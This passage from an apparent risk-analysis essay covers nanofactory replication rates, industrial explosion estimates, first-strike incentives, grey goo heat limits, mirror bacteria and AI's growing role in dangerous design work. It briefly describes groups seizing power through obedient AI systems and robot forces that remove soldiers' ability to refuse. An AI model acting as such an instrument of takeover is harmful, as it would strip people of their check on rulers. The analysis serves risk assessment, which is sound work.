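Hanson also feared that governments would do badly if they planned around extreme and unlikely scenarios, and he cited the policy world's response to extreme nanotechnology scenarios as an example. He thought it wrong to look for new benefits of stronger government without looking equally hard for new harms. Both points are good reasons to be careful about remedies, but they don't reduce the danger.

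### What a fabricator would change

The most worrying change may be that an attacker would need fewer accomplices. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, one person currently has a much harder time causing existential harm than several people acting together. This is reassuring because few ideologies could unite such a group. If a fabricator did the work of four members of a five-person team, the fifth could act without finding anyone who agreed with him. Possible attackers would then include the many individuals whose beliefs are too strange to attract a group.

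A fabricator could also raise E for several weapons at once. At present, chemical, nuclear and biological weapons require different experts with different suppliers. Someone whose fabricator helped with all three could choose the route with the weakest barriers. Suppose a government blocks each route with 90 per cent reliability. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one route is open is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. This makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but it does not triple the number of attempts, since each attacker probably tries one route at a time.

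E is still much smaller than the number of machines, because it includes only people who can get past every remaining barrier. Suppose ten million people own a fabricator and 1 per cent of them could use it to make something that would end civilization, so that E is 100,000. If P is one in a million, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 a year, or ten in a century, and the chance of getting through the century without one is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000.

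Restricting access reduces E directly, but only a very large reduction helps much in this example. If half of the able people lose access, the expected number falls from ten to five, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in the century falls only from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. This is also why halving the number of attackers does little in Bostrom's account, even though it doubles median survival in Sotos's formula. If access shrinks to 1,000 able people, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance is about 10 per cent. Below that level, each further halving of access roughly halves the risk.

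Such a reduction is easiest to make early. For its first few years, a dangerous new technology may require specialised equipment and be usable only by people in a certain kind of laboratory. Bostrom thinks screening those people could make a real difference during that time and give governments time to prepare something more lasting, such as the surveillance he considers the more general remedy. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine.

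The risk depends on who keeps access as well as on how many people do. A rule that limited powerful biological fabricators to qualified biologists would exclude nearly everyone, but Righetti considers those biologists 30 times as likely as the general public to try to make a virus. Because there are so few biologists, the rule would still reduce the total risk, though by much less than one might expect from the number of people excluded. The biologists would also need checks of their own.

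## Would fast, cheap production make war or a seizure of power more likely?

States already have weapons, soldiers and engineers, so a fabricator would give them fewer new abilities than it would give a lone attacker, but it would let them produce weapons faster. A state that could multiply its factories in weeks might build an arsenal before its rivals could respond. A ruler with automated factories and weapons would also need the cooperation of fewer people.

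### Thirty doublings

Going from one kilogram of production machinery to a million tonnes is a billion-fold increase, or about 30 doublings. The table shows how long that takes at Drexler's doubling time, at Snodin's minimum rate for consequential APM (if all the output is more machinery), and at one doubling a year, roughly what some researchers expect of robot factories. The last column assumes that making a kilogram of machinery takes 20 megajoules, which is within the range that *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by the physicist Damon Binder, gives for the minimum energy chemically required to make most materials.

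| Doubling time | From 1 kg to a million tonnes | Gain from a one-day head start | Power needed for the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds | 3.5 days | 400-fold | 1,000 gigawatts |
| 3 days | 90 days | 26 per cent | 39 gigawatts |
| 1 year | 30 years | 0.2 per cent | 0.3 gigawatts |

A robot factory would not start at one kilogram. If it weighed 1,000 tonnes, it would need only ten doublings to reach a million.

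At Drexler's speed, the last doubling looks impossible in practice. The nanofactories would need 500,000 tonnes of feedstock in under three hours, about the cargo of three large bulk carriers. They would use energy at about a twentieth of the current global rate. If even a tenth of that energy escaped as heat, they would have to shed as much heat as 50 large nuclear reactors.

Suppose instead that a state has one nanofactory and a one-gigawatt power station, which supplies enough power to make 50 kilograms of machinery a second. The nanofactory and its copies could double in number 19 times in a little over two days, when they would weigh about 500 tonnes in total. The power supply would then limit output to about 4,300 tonnes a day, so making a million tonnes would take nearly eight months. This is much slower than 3.5 days, but it would still alarm neighbouring states. If the output were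 one-kilogram drones, the state would make over four million a day, about as many as Ukraine made in all of 2025.

To grow faster, the state would have to build more power stations. Binder estimates that solar power systems designed for rapid copying would take at least ten days to a month to double. He thinks nanotechnology would face much the same limit if it had to store power overnight and send it long distances. If it did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

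However fast nanofactories multiply, they can make only what somebody has already designed. A state with a million tonnes of nanofactories and no good weapon designs would still need to invent and test some, although it could make prototypes very quickly.

### Reasons to strike first

Chris Phoenix, one of Open Philanthropy's interviewees, thinks this speed could start a war. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he reasons that a factory that copied itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month, so a country with a sufficient lead could turn that lead into a decisive military advantage. Its rivals, expecting this, might race to catch up or attack first. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, a 2008 book chapter he wrote with Mike Treder, argues that most nanotechnology poses no significant catastrophic risk but that molecular manufacturing,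 another name for APM, may.

The leader might also attack a country that was about to acquire the technology, because its own APM-based defences might not stop APM-based weapons. It could wreck the other country's technological base or impose very intrusive surveillance. Phoenix doubted that the threat of retaliation would prevent this, since the possible attacks and defences would change too quickly for either side to calculate what it would lose in a war. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann have also warned that molecular manufacturing could set off an unstable arms race.

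Inspectors would struggle to reassure anyone about a rival's arsenal if weapons could be produced quickly. Between monthly inspections, an arsenal that doubled every year would grow by 6 per cent, while one that doubled every three days would grow a thousandfold.

The Cold War offers a partial test of this argument. According to Bostrom, nuclear strategists widely believe that the rivalry became more stable by the mid-1960s, once both superpowers had a reasonably secure ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, known as a second-strike capability. Until then, American war plans had put much more emphasis on attacking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. Submarines helped most, because an attacker could almost never expect to find them all. Silos on land were less stabilising, because a country with enough missiles to be sure that some survived might also have enough to destroy the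 other side's missiles.

On this account, peace depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, and a larger arsenal doesn't automatically change that. If an attacker could destroy each of a rival's 1,000 warheads with 99.9 per cent reliability, and failures were independent, there would still be about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) that at least one warhead survived, and few leaders would accept that risk of losing a city.

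Fast production would be most dangerous if it helped a state find submarines or shoot down missiles. Bostrom imagines an unstable Cold War in which submarines are easy to track, warheads are easier to destroy and launches are hard to detect. Huge numbers of cheap underwater sensors might make submarines easy to track. A state that expected to lose its deterrent within a year would have a reason to fight while it still had one. Countries without nuclear weapons would have less protection to begin with.

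A temporary advantage doesn't always lead to war. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and never attacked the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because the United States had few bombs at first and expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build one.

The importance of a head start depends on how quickly production capacity doubles. If it doubled once a year, a country six months behind would have about 70 per cent of the leader's capacity, so both sides would have time to negotiate. If it doubled every few days and energy were plentiful, the same delay could give the leader a decisive advantage.

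Phoenix also believed that a secret government project might succeed without outsiders noticing. He had once considered such a project safer than open development by hobbyists and academics. He changed his mind because open development would be more gradual and less likely to give one country a large lead. But open development would also give more individuals access to the technology, including the few who want a catastrophe.

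### The industrial explosion

Robot factories could bring a slower version of the same problem without any breakthrough in chemistry. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages of growth that start once AI can do most of the thinking that production requires.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI systems could advise them minute by minute, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could move into manual work. Forethought guesses that better workers, better-run firms and extra workers would together raise physical output about tenfold.

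In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A single robot probably could not build another, but a network of factories could make all the parts and machines needed for more factories. Forethought expects the third stage, nanotechnology, to be faster because small machines can copy themselves more quickly than large ones.

Forethought used two methods to estimate how fast robots could double at first. One uses figures for American manufacturers, which in 2022 used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce about $2.6 trillion of value. If all that value had been new factories and machines, the capital would have doubled in about two years. Running factories day and night under very capable AI management might cut this to a year or less.

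The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthened this estimate to one or two years because building new factories quickly is expensive, then shortened it to about a year because AI would replace human planners and managers.

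Both methods are crude, and Forethought describes the work as a rough research note. In the main text, Forethought suggests that the initial doubling time might be about a year, but in an appendix it concludes that it would probably be a few years. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, a middle value, and the first doubling takes a year, 30 doublings would take about six years instead of 30. The doubling time can't keep halving forever, so Forethought used biology to estimate a minimum. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Even if the doubling time never fell below that of rats, 30 doublings would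 take less than eight years.

Binder (2026), of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work and all output went into expansion. A steelworks needs ore and electricity, a power station needs steel, and both need machinery, so the limit is the highest rate at which every industry can grow together without any running short of supplies.

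He found a doubling time of about a year using American data from 2017. The next table comes from the fuller calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, for factories that run around the clock. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the continuous growth rate g.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
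| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy cost more | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Building takes time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Today's economy couldn't start growing this quickly, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to double about four years after full automation and to double again two years later. By then there would be tens of millions of robots.

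The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it looks. Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its factory-capital method, and Binder thanks one of Forethought's researchers for comments. Both estimates also assume that AI can do the work.

### Could something stop it?

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. Binder replies that this implies full automation won't happen. His arithmetic may be right, but it's also possible that full automation won't happen. One reader of Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

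The economist Ioana Marinescu discusses a related doubt in the podcast episode *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*. In her model with Konrad Kording, the economy has an intelligence sector and a physical sector, and output levels off however much AI improves. This is plausible if AI can only give better advice to a limited number of workers and machines. It is less plausible if AI can run robots that build more robots, because the physical sector would then grow too.

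Some jobs might be hard to automate. Binder argues that this would not matter much at first, because people who had lost other jobs could do them. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before there was a shortage of workers. His argument works best for tasks that anyone can learn. If the remaining task were repairing the machines that make advanced chips, few of the unemployed could do it.

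Energy looks like a tighter limit. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar-powered factories would take longer to double than Forethought allows. Binder's figures partly support this. An economy using current solar technology and little human labour would take about 17 months to double, compared with seven months if it burned fossil fuels. Oil could not sustain the faster growth for long, because the world has only enough to build about twice today's stock of factories, buildings and machines, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

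These limits would slow growth but not necessarily stop it. The more serious uncertainty, which input-output tables cannot resolve, is whether companies can build robots that do the work, run without human repair and make their own most complicated parts.

### Ruling without workers or soldiers

Rulers usually depend on many people, who can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Binder fears that automation would remove this protection. He thinks governments answer to their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Some rulers with large oil revenues already ignore their citizens, and Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

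The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can still listen to them. Oil-rich rulers also still need soldiers to guard the wells and put down revolts. Machines that made, operated and repaired weapons would remove that need too. This could matter more for a coup than the extra wealth, because soldiers can refuse orders that machines might follow.

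In the early years of automation, human armies would still have most of the weapons, so a group that seized a few factories could not defeat them. The danger of a seizure of power would grow as robot forces became large enough to fight without human soldiers, especially if a few people controlled them all.

A group might not need a government's budget to start building a self-expanding industry. In a simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investors put a share of the existing economy's output into an autonomous sector that reinvests everything it makes. The economy's total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 per cent of GDP, and in about 12 years if they invest 0.1 per cent. In the United States, 0.1 per cent of GDP is roughly $30 billion a year, which the largest technology companies could afford. A group investing that amount probably could not seize power unnoticed,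 because it would have to hide the industry for 12 years as it grew as large as the rest of the economy.

### One country outgrowing the rest

A country might also come to dominate the world without fighting. Tom Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If every economy grows at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if more output allows faster growth, the largest economy pulls ahead. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

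Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, with k equal to 1/600. After nine years the outputs are 600 and 100, so the leader's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. The formula then gives infinite output for the leader in year ten, so it can only describe growth up to some physical limit.

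However, the other countries can trade with one another and may together be larger than the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of all the others could outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country would need more than half of world output. He thinks this is possible because Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent.

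The leader would also lose a lot by cutting off trade, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson doesn't think this would stop a determined government, because fast enough growth might quickly make up the loss.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* takes the spread of technology more seriously. A leading country has to invent things, but its rivals can buy them, take them apart and copy them. American AI companies, for example, would want to sell their services to German factories, which would then build the new robots in Germany. One reader replied that leaks would stop once AI systems had replaced the human staff who might talk to spies. That would protect laboratory secrets, but rivals could still copy any product on sale.

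Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the others only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this effort would most likely come from a group of countries, such as the United States and its allies, extending existing export controls on AI chips. It could also come from a small group that takes over the leading country and uses obedient AI systems to enforce the controls.

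In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) also found that an early lead could shrink or grow. He simulated two competing economies under thousands of different assumptions. In some simulations, the follower caught up as technology spread. In others, the gap kept growing because the leader used its profits to build more hardware or learned so much from using its AI systems. The gap could keep growing even if AI did not speed up its own improvement. The follower was much more likely to catch up if it acted while the gap was small.

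The simulations can't show how likely each outcome is, because nobody knows the right values for the assumptions. They also assume that AI systems can fully replace human workers and that their owners can control them. But the result about timing is useful for threat models, because it suggests that a government that waited for clear evidence that a rival's lead was growing might miss its best chance to respond.

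### Do authoritarian states have an advantage?

In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to advanced AI but win the industrial race that follows. An authoritarian government could seize land for factories, ignore residents' objections and make people consume less. If two equal economies could each grow at 80 per cent a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years.

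Binder's model of the early years suggests that forcing people to save more would give a much smaller advantage. If construction were immediate, an economy that reinvested nearly everything would double its electricity output in 2.4 years, and one that reinvested half would take 2.6. The difference is small because existing factories could make only so many machine tools and power stations at first. Construction delays of half a year would lengthen the 2.6 years to 4.3, so a democracy with slow planning rules could lose more time to permits than to its citizens' spending.

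Alliances give democracies an advantage of their own. According to Davidson, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. An authoritarian state that built factories faster might still have fewer trading partners and less access to the best AI systems. The advantage it gains from building faster therefore seems real but modest, and democracies could reduce it by approving power stations more quickly.

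### More to share and less to fight over

Cheap production could also make war less likely. Phoenix expected APM to bring cheap solar power and to let poor people make things they now die without. Binder thinks many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base, so a country short of an important product might be able to make it instead of fighting for it. Phoenix was also hopeful because people had not pursued many of the potentially dangerous uses of biotechnology.

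Bostrom warned that automated manufacturing could make conquest profitable again. Some scholars think peace has lasted partly because conquest is no longer very profitable. Robots might change that by letting a conqueror build and run factories on captured land without a willing local workforce.

Fast, cheap production could make war less likely at first and more likely later. Early abundance might ease disputes over food, fuel and water, but continued growth would eventually bring scarcity back. Binder's solar figures imply that covering all the world's land with panels would supply about 330 times as much power as the world uses now. That is a little more than eight doublings, so if power use doubled every two years, an economy that relied on solar power would run out of land in about 17 years. Neighbours might start fighting over deserts long before that.

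The remaining hope is that new weapons would replace nuclear and biological ones. Umbrello and Baum suggested that states with cheap precision weapons might see less need for nuclear arms. A weapon that can destroy a radar station without killing people in the nearby town is less dangerous to humanity than a hydrogen bomb, and it may be more useful militarily.

The effect of new weapons on the total risk depends on whether states give up the old ones. Suppose the yearly chance of a nuclear war is 0.5 per cent and the war would kill a billion people, for an expected toll of five million a year. If new weapons replace nuclear arms completely and make war ten times as likely, but each war kills only 50 million people, the expected toll falls to 2.5 million a year. If states keep their nuclear weapons and one in ten of the new wars turns nuclear, the expected toll rises to about 7.5 million.

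The states with the weakest conventional forces would probably be the last to give up their nuclear weapons. NATO relied heavily on nuclear weapons during the Cold War because it feared that Soviet conventional forces would overrun western Europe. A country that fell behind in automated production would be the most afraid of attack and would have a similar reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

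## Could self-replicating machines or organisms spread out of control?

The owners of factories in an arms race could stop production by cutting off the power or the feedstock. A machine that found its own power and materials outdoors could keep copying itself after everyone wanted it to stop. The best-known example is grey goo, a scenario in which tiny machines turn living things into more machines until little else is left. Nobody knows whether such machines are possible. Mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules, might also spread out of control, and biologists are probably closer to making them than anyone is to making grey goo.

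### Where grey goo came from

The physicist Freeman Dyson discussed self-reproducing machines in a 1972 lecture, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Drexler made the danger of runaway replication famous in *Engines of Creation*. He imagined artificial "plants" that crowded out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduced the biosphere to dust within days. Such replicators are known as "grey goo", though they need not be grey or sticky. Drexler argued that they could outcompete living things without being valuable themselves, and he thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to release them.

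Runaway self-replication was a natural worry in 1986, when Drexler expected tiny free-moving assemblers to do the manufacturing. By the time of *Nanosystems*, he had moved the machinery into fixed factories. In 2004 he and Phoenix published "Safe exponential manufacturing". Drexler (2004) summarized its message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that systems that don't copy themselves are simpler and more efficient for molecular manufacturing. If so, a company would have no commercial reason to build dangerous self-replicating ones.

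In a Times Higher Education article, Drexler called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" and complained that talk of it had drawn attention away from strategic competition between countries. He had a reason to play the scenario down, because the fear had hurt his field. Phoenix told GiveWell that leaders of the nanotechnology industry had turned against APM partly because they worried that its perceived risks would cost them government funding. But the engineering argument doesn't depend on Drexler's motives.

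### What a factory can't do outdoors

Since 2005, hobbyists have been building RepRap, a 3D printer that prints the plastic parts for another RepRap. It can't spread on its own, because someone has to supply the filament, motors and electricity and assemble the parts. A nanofactory would do far more of the work itself, but it would still need purified molecules, power and design files.

Phoenix listed five further things that grey goo would require. The table compares them with Drexler's nanofactory and with a bacterium.

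| Requirement | Nanofactory | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny, mobile body that can build a copy | Desktop-sized or larger, and fixed | Yes |
| A tiny, mobile feedstock processor | No, people supply purified molecules | Enzymes break down food |
| A small, efficient controller in each machine | No, the design files come from outside | Genes |
| A way to gather materials | None | Absorbs nutrients from its surroundings |
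| Too small to clean up easily | No | About a thousandth of a millimetre long |

A replicator would also have to find the right elements in the right amounts. Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, compared Drexler's designs with living tissue in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). The designs were 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, while the human body is 0.2 per cent. This shortage could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a designer could probably choose a recipe that needs less sulphur.

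### The heat limit

Freitas's paper was the first systematic attempt to quantify the threat. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, had "a number of concerns" about it, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) he thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly consisted of generalities.

Freitas's smallest plausible replicator contains about 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10^-18 kg and copies itself in about 100 seconds. He put the mass of all life on Earth at 5 × 10^15 kg. About 23 per cent of that is carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of replicators. Growing from one replicator to that mass takes about 109 doublings, or three hours at 100 seconds each. Freitas got about two hours because he assumed each new part could start work before the rest of its machine was complete.

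The replicators would also have to travel. If they drifted on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the planet from one place. They would need only 40 minutes if they started from a million evenly spaced places. An accident would start in one place, so it would spread much more slowly than a well-planned attack launched from many.

Heat sets a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. The Earth can lose extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. The shortest possible time for the final doubling is therefore

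t = E / (AεσT⁴ − S),

where E is the heat released, A is the Earth's surface area, T is its average temperature in kelvins and S is the sunlight it absorbs. The other two symbols are the surface's efficiency as a radiator (ε, which he set at 0.97) and a physical constant (σ). His simplified Earth starts at 8°C.

| Average surface temperature | Final doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Final doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
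|---|---|---|
| 12°C | About 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only 4°C would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. In 2000, he thought 4°C was near the smallest warming that scientists would notice immediately. Faster replicators would warm the planet more, so people would notice them sooner.

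The 20-month estimate is rough. It covers only the final doubling, and the earlier doublings that the same heat limit slows would together take about another 20 months. But it is also based on 100 megajoules for every kilogram of life on Earth, when less than a quarter of that mass could become replicators. If only the replicators' own construction released much heat, the whole process would take four or five months at the same 4°C of warming, which would still give people time to notice.

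The energy assumption matters more. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, and at that rate replicators would release so little heat that there would be almost no warning. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. He calculated that living things, even after billions of years of evolution, use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. His assumption of 100 megajoules per kilogram therefore seems reasonable for early replicators, but it may not hold for later ones.

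There could also be a great many replicators before governments detected their heat. In one of Freitas's examples, heat starts to slow the replicators' growth when their total mass reaches 50 million tonnes, which a single replicator and its copies could in theory reach in under three hours. That would be only 0.001 per cent of the mass of life, and converting the rest would take about seven months.

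Slow replicators could avoid producing noticeable heat, but they would need many years, and plant growth might replace some of what they consumed. Freitas thought people could find them by sampling soil and water.

Freitas's most worrying variant is airborne dust that builds itself from gases in the air and runs on sunlight. If someone released it all over the world, it could block out the sun in about two days. Instruments of the time could detect it once it blocked 1 per cent of sunlight, but about three and a half hours later it would block nearly all of it. Freitas hoped better dust monitors could detect it at a hundred-millionth of its final mass. At his copying rate, that would still leave only about 14 hours. He concluded that every scenario he examined seemed to allow early detection, but for this one, monitors and defences would have to be ready in advance.

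### Accident or design?

Drexler now thinks grey goo could not happen by accident. The table of requirements shows why. A fault in a nanofactory would not give it a way to gather and digest leaves, just as a fault in a car's fuel pump doesn't turn the car into an oil refinery. If he is right, grey goo would be a danger only if somebody deliberately built it, so it is not a Type-0 vulnerability, Bostrom's term for a hidden risk that causes devastation by accident.

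Phoenix thinks someone will probably try to make grey goo eventually, even though it would serve no practical purpose. He and Drexler expect other dangers from APM to arrive well before it. Jones considers a grey goo catastrophe distant and perhaps unlikely. Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, said in 2014 that grey goo was unlikely to be a risk for at least decades, because it would need both self-replication and the ability to use general feedstock. Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain whether grey goo was possible, how much APM would help someone make it, and whether anyone would want to.

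Freitas also thought an accident very unlikely, with one exception. Researchers trying to create general-purpose artificial life might accidentally produce a dangerous replicator, perhaps by letting designs vary at random and keeping the ones that copied themselves best. He wanted an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, but would have allowed computer simulations to continue.

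The claim that such machines would have no practical purpose may be the weakest part of the reassuring argument. Phoenix himself hoped that APM would produce machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air. A factory could make those machines, but if they could copy themselves in the open air, an operator might need to release only a few. An engineer trying to save money could then build most of what Phoenix listed without wanting to destroy the world. A serious proposal of that kind would be a good reason to worry more about accidents.

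A replicator might also be easier to build if it consumed only one material. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk could come from simple machines that consumed something uniform and rich in energy, such as the asphalt in roads. These machines could not consume the biosphere, but if they destroyed a country's roads, it would have trouble getting food to its cities.

### Life in the mirror

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Scientists might eventually make one in a laboratory, but it couldn't evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and this change would have to happen all at once.

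In December 2024, 38 scientists called for nobody to create mirror bacteria. Some of them had long hoped to do so, and most had started out sceptical of the danger. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such bacteria could escape much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not work on them.

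Mirror bacteria could endanger people because the immune system recognises many germs by the shape of their molecules, and it might miss mirror-image ones. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to recognise an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. If the body couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the person. They might not need to adapt to a particular host, so one strain might infect people, animals and plants.

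The obvious weakness in this argument is that many nutrients are also left- or right-handed, and mirror bacteria would be worse at using them. Adamala and colleagues accept this but point out that common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and that many environments contain enough of these. A sceptic could accept the immune evidence and still doubt that a badly fed bacterium would spread across the world, and no one can test that directly without making the organism.

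Adamala and colleagues say only that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. That may be enough for their case, because they see little benefit in taking the risk. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. Making the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature would not eliminate the risk, because the bacteria might evolve to live without it or somebody could remove the safeguard.

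The same scientists estimate that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) still described it as hypothetical. But several companies already sell short strands of mirror DNA, according to *Mirror Life*, a 2025 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. The briefing also reports that the US National Science Foundation funded preparatory work in 2019, awarding nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to design, build and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells.

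Calls for restraint have since spread beyond the original group. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with China in particular, because mirror life could be a global catastrophe no matter who creates it. It also recommends openness over secrecy, because the materials and skills are already spread around the world.

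Deciding how much related research to restrict is harder. Adamala and colleagues propose stopping work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, along with the production of a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but leaving most research on individual mirror molecules alone. The US National Academies held a workshop on mirror biology at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, where participants considered whether to treat mirror molecules and living cells as points on a "slippery slope" (National Academies, 2026).

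### Why copying outdoors matters most

A population of bacteria or machines grows when new copies appear faster than old ones disappear. If each one makes b copies a week on average and a share d of them is lost each week, the population after t weeks has grown by a factor of

e^((b − d)t).

Suppose ordinary bacteria in a patch of soil have a birth rate (b) and a death rate (d) of 1 per week, so their numbers stay level. A mirror version feeds badly, so b = 0.5, but few things kill it, so d = 0.1. Its numbers double every 12 days, and one cell becomes about a billion in a year. These figures are invented, but they show how a slow, poorly fed organism could still spread if it had few enemies.

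For a nanofactory left in a field, b is zero because it couldn't copy itself without someone to supply it, even if it might double in three hours indoors. A short doubling time is therefore a poor guide to the danger of uncontrolled spread. A threat model should include what a machine or organism needs from people before it can make a copy, and how quickly anything outdoors would destroy the copies. Both could be the same whether it is made of diamond, protein or mirror DNA.

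The National Academies take a similar approach in *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), a report on cells that scientists build from molecular parts. Its assessment starts with whether a synthetic cell contains genetic material and whether it can replicate, with or without such material. It then covers the cell's intended use, how long it would persist in the environment and whether it could evolve. The report finds that synthetic cells do not generally create fundamentally new categories of risk. This finding is consistent with the warning about mirror bacteria, because the report treats mirror biochemistry as a neighbouring field and most of the synthetic cells it considers could not replicate.

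A nanofactory that cannot spread could still make something that can, such as mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules have the same atoms and bonds as ordinary ones, so a nanofactory able to build complex biological molecules could probably build their mirror images too. Adamala and colleagues want anyone who tries to create mirror bacteria to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. APM could make some of those steps much easier.

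## What changes when AI systems design the products and run the machines?

Making a mirror bacterium, or most of the other dangerous things a fabricator might make more feasible, would take years of design and laboratory work. AI systems already do some work of this kind. They can advise a human attacker, design products and processes, or operate labs and factories, and each role lowers different barriers.

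| Role of the AI | Barriers it lowers | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Design knowledge, planning, a little of the skill | All the physical work |
| Designer | Design, perhaps including things no expert knows how to make | Build and test the designs |
| Operator | Hands-on skill, scale, the need for accomplices | Deliver supplies, make repairs, handle surprises |

### Adviser, designer and operator

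AI advice helps most with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. On eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours, the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang had expert scores. Hong and colleagues found no clear gain when beginners had to do the work by hand.

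The AI models in Zhang's study often did better alone than the novices using them. How much an AI adviser helps depends on whether the user asks the right questions and recognises a good answer, so an AI that acted alone might be more capable than these studies suggest.

Some of the people asking AI systems for help are already experts. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Much of the same research also serves medicine, so this doesn't prove that the scientists wanted a weapon.

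AI systems have designed working viruses but, as far as is known, no new weapon. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models trained on DNA had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses are harmless to people, and the models started from a well-studied natural virus. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, knew of no credible claim that AI had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon, and wrote that AI had mainly made steps on existing routes easier.

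A state with plenty of nanofactories but few weapon designs would gain a great deal from an AI that could supply more.

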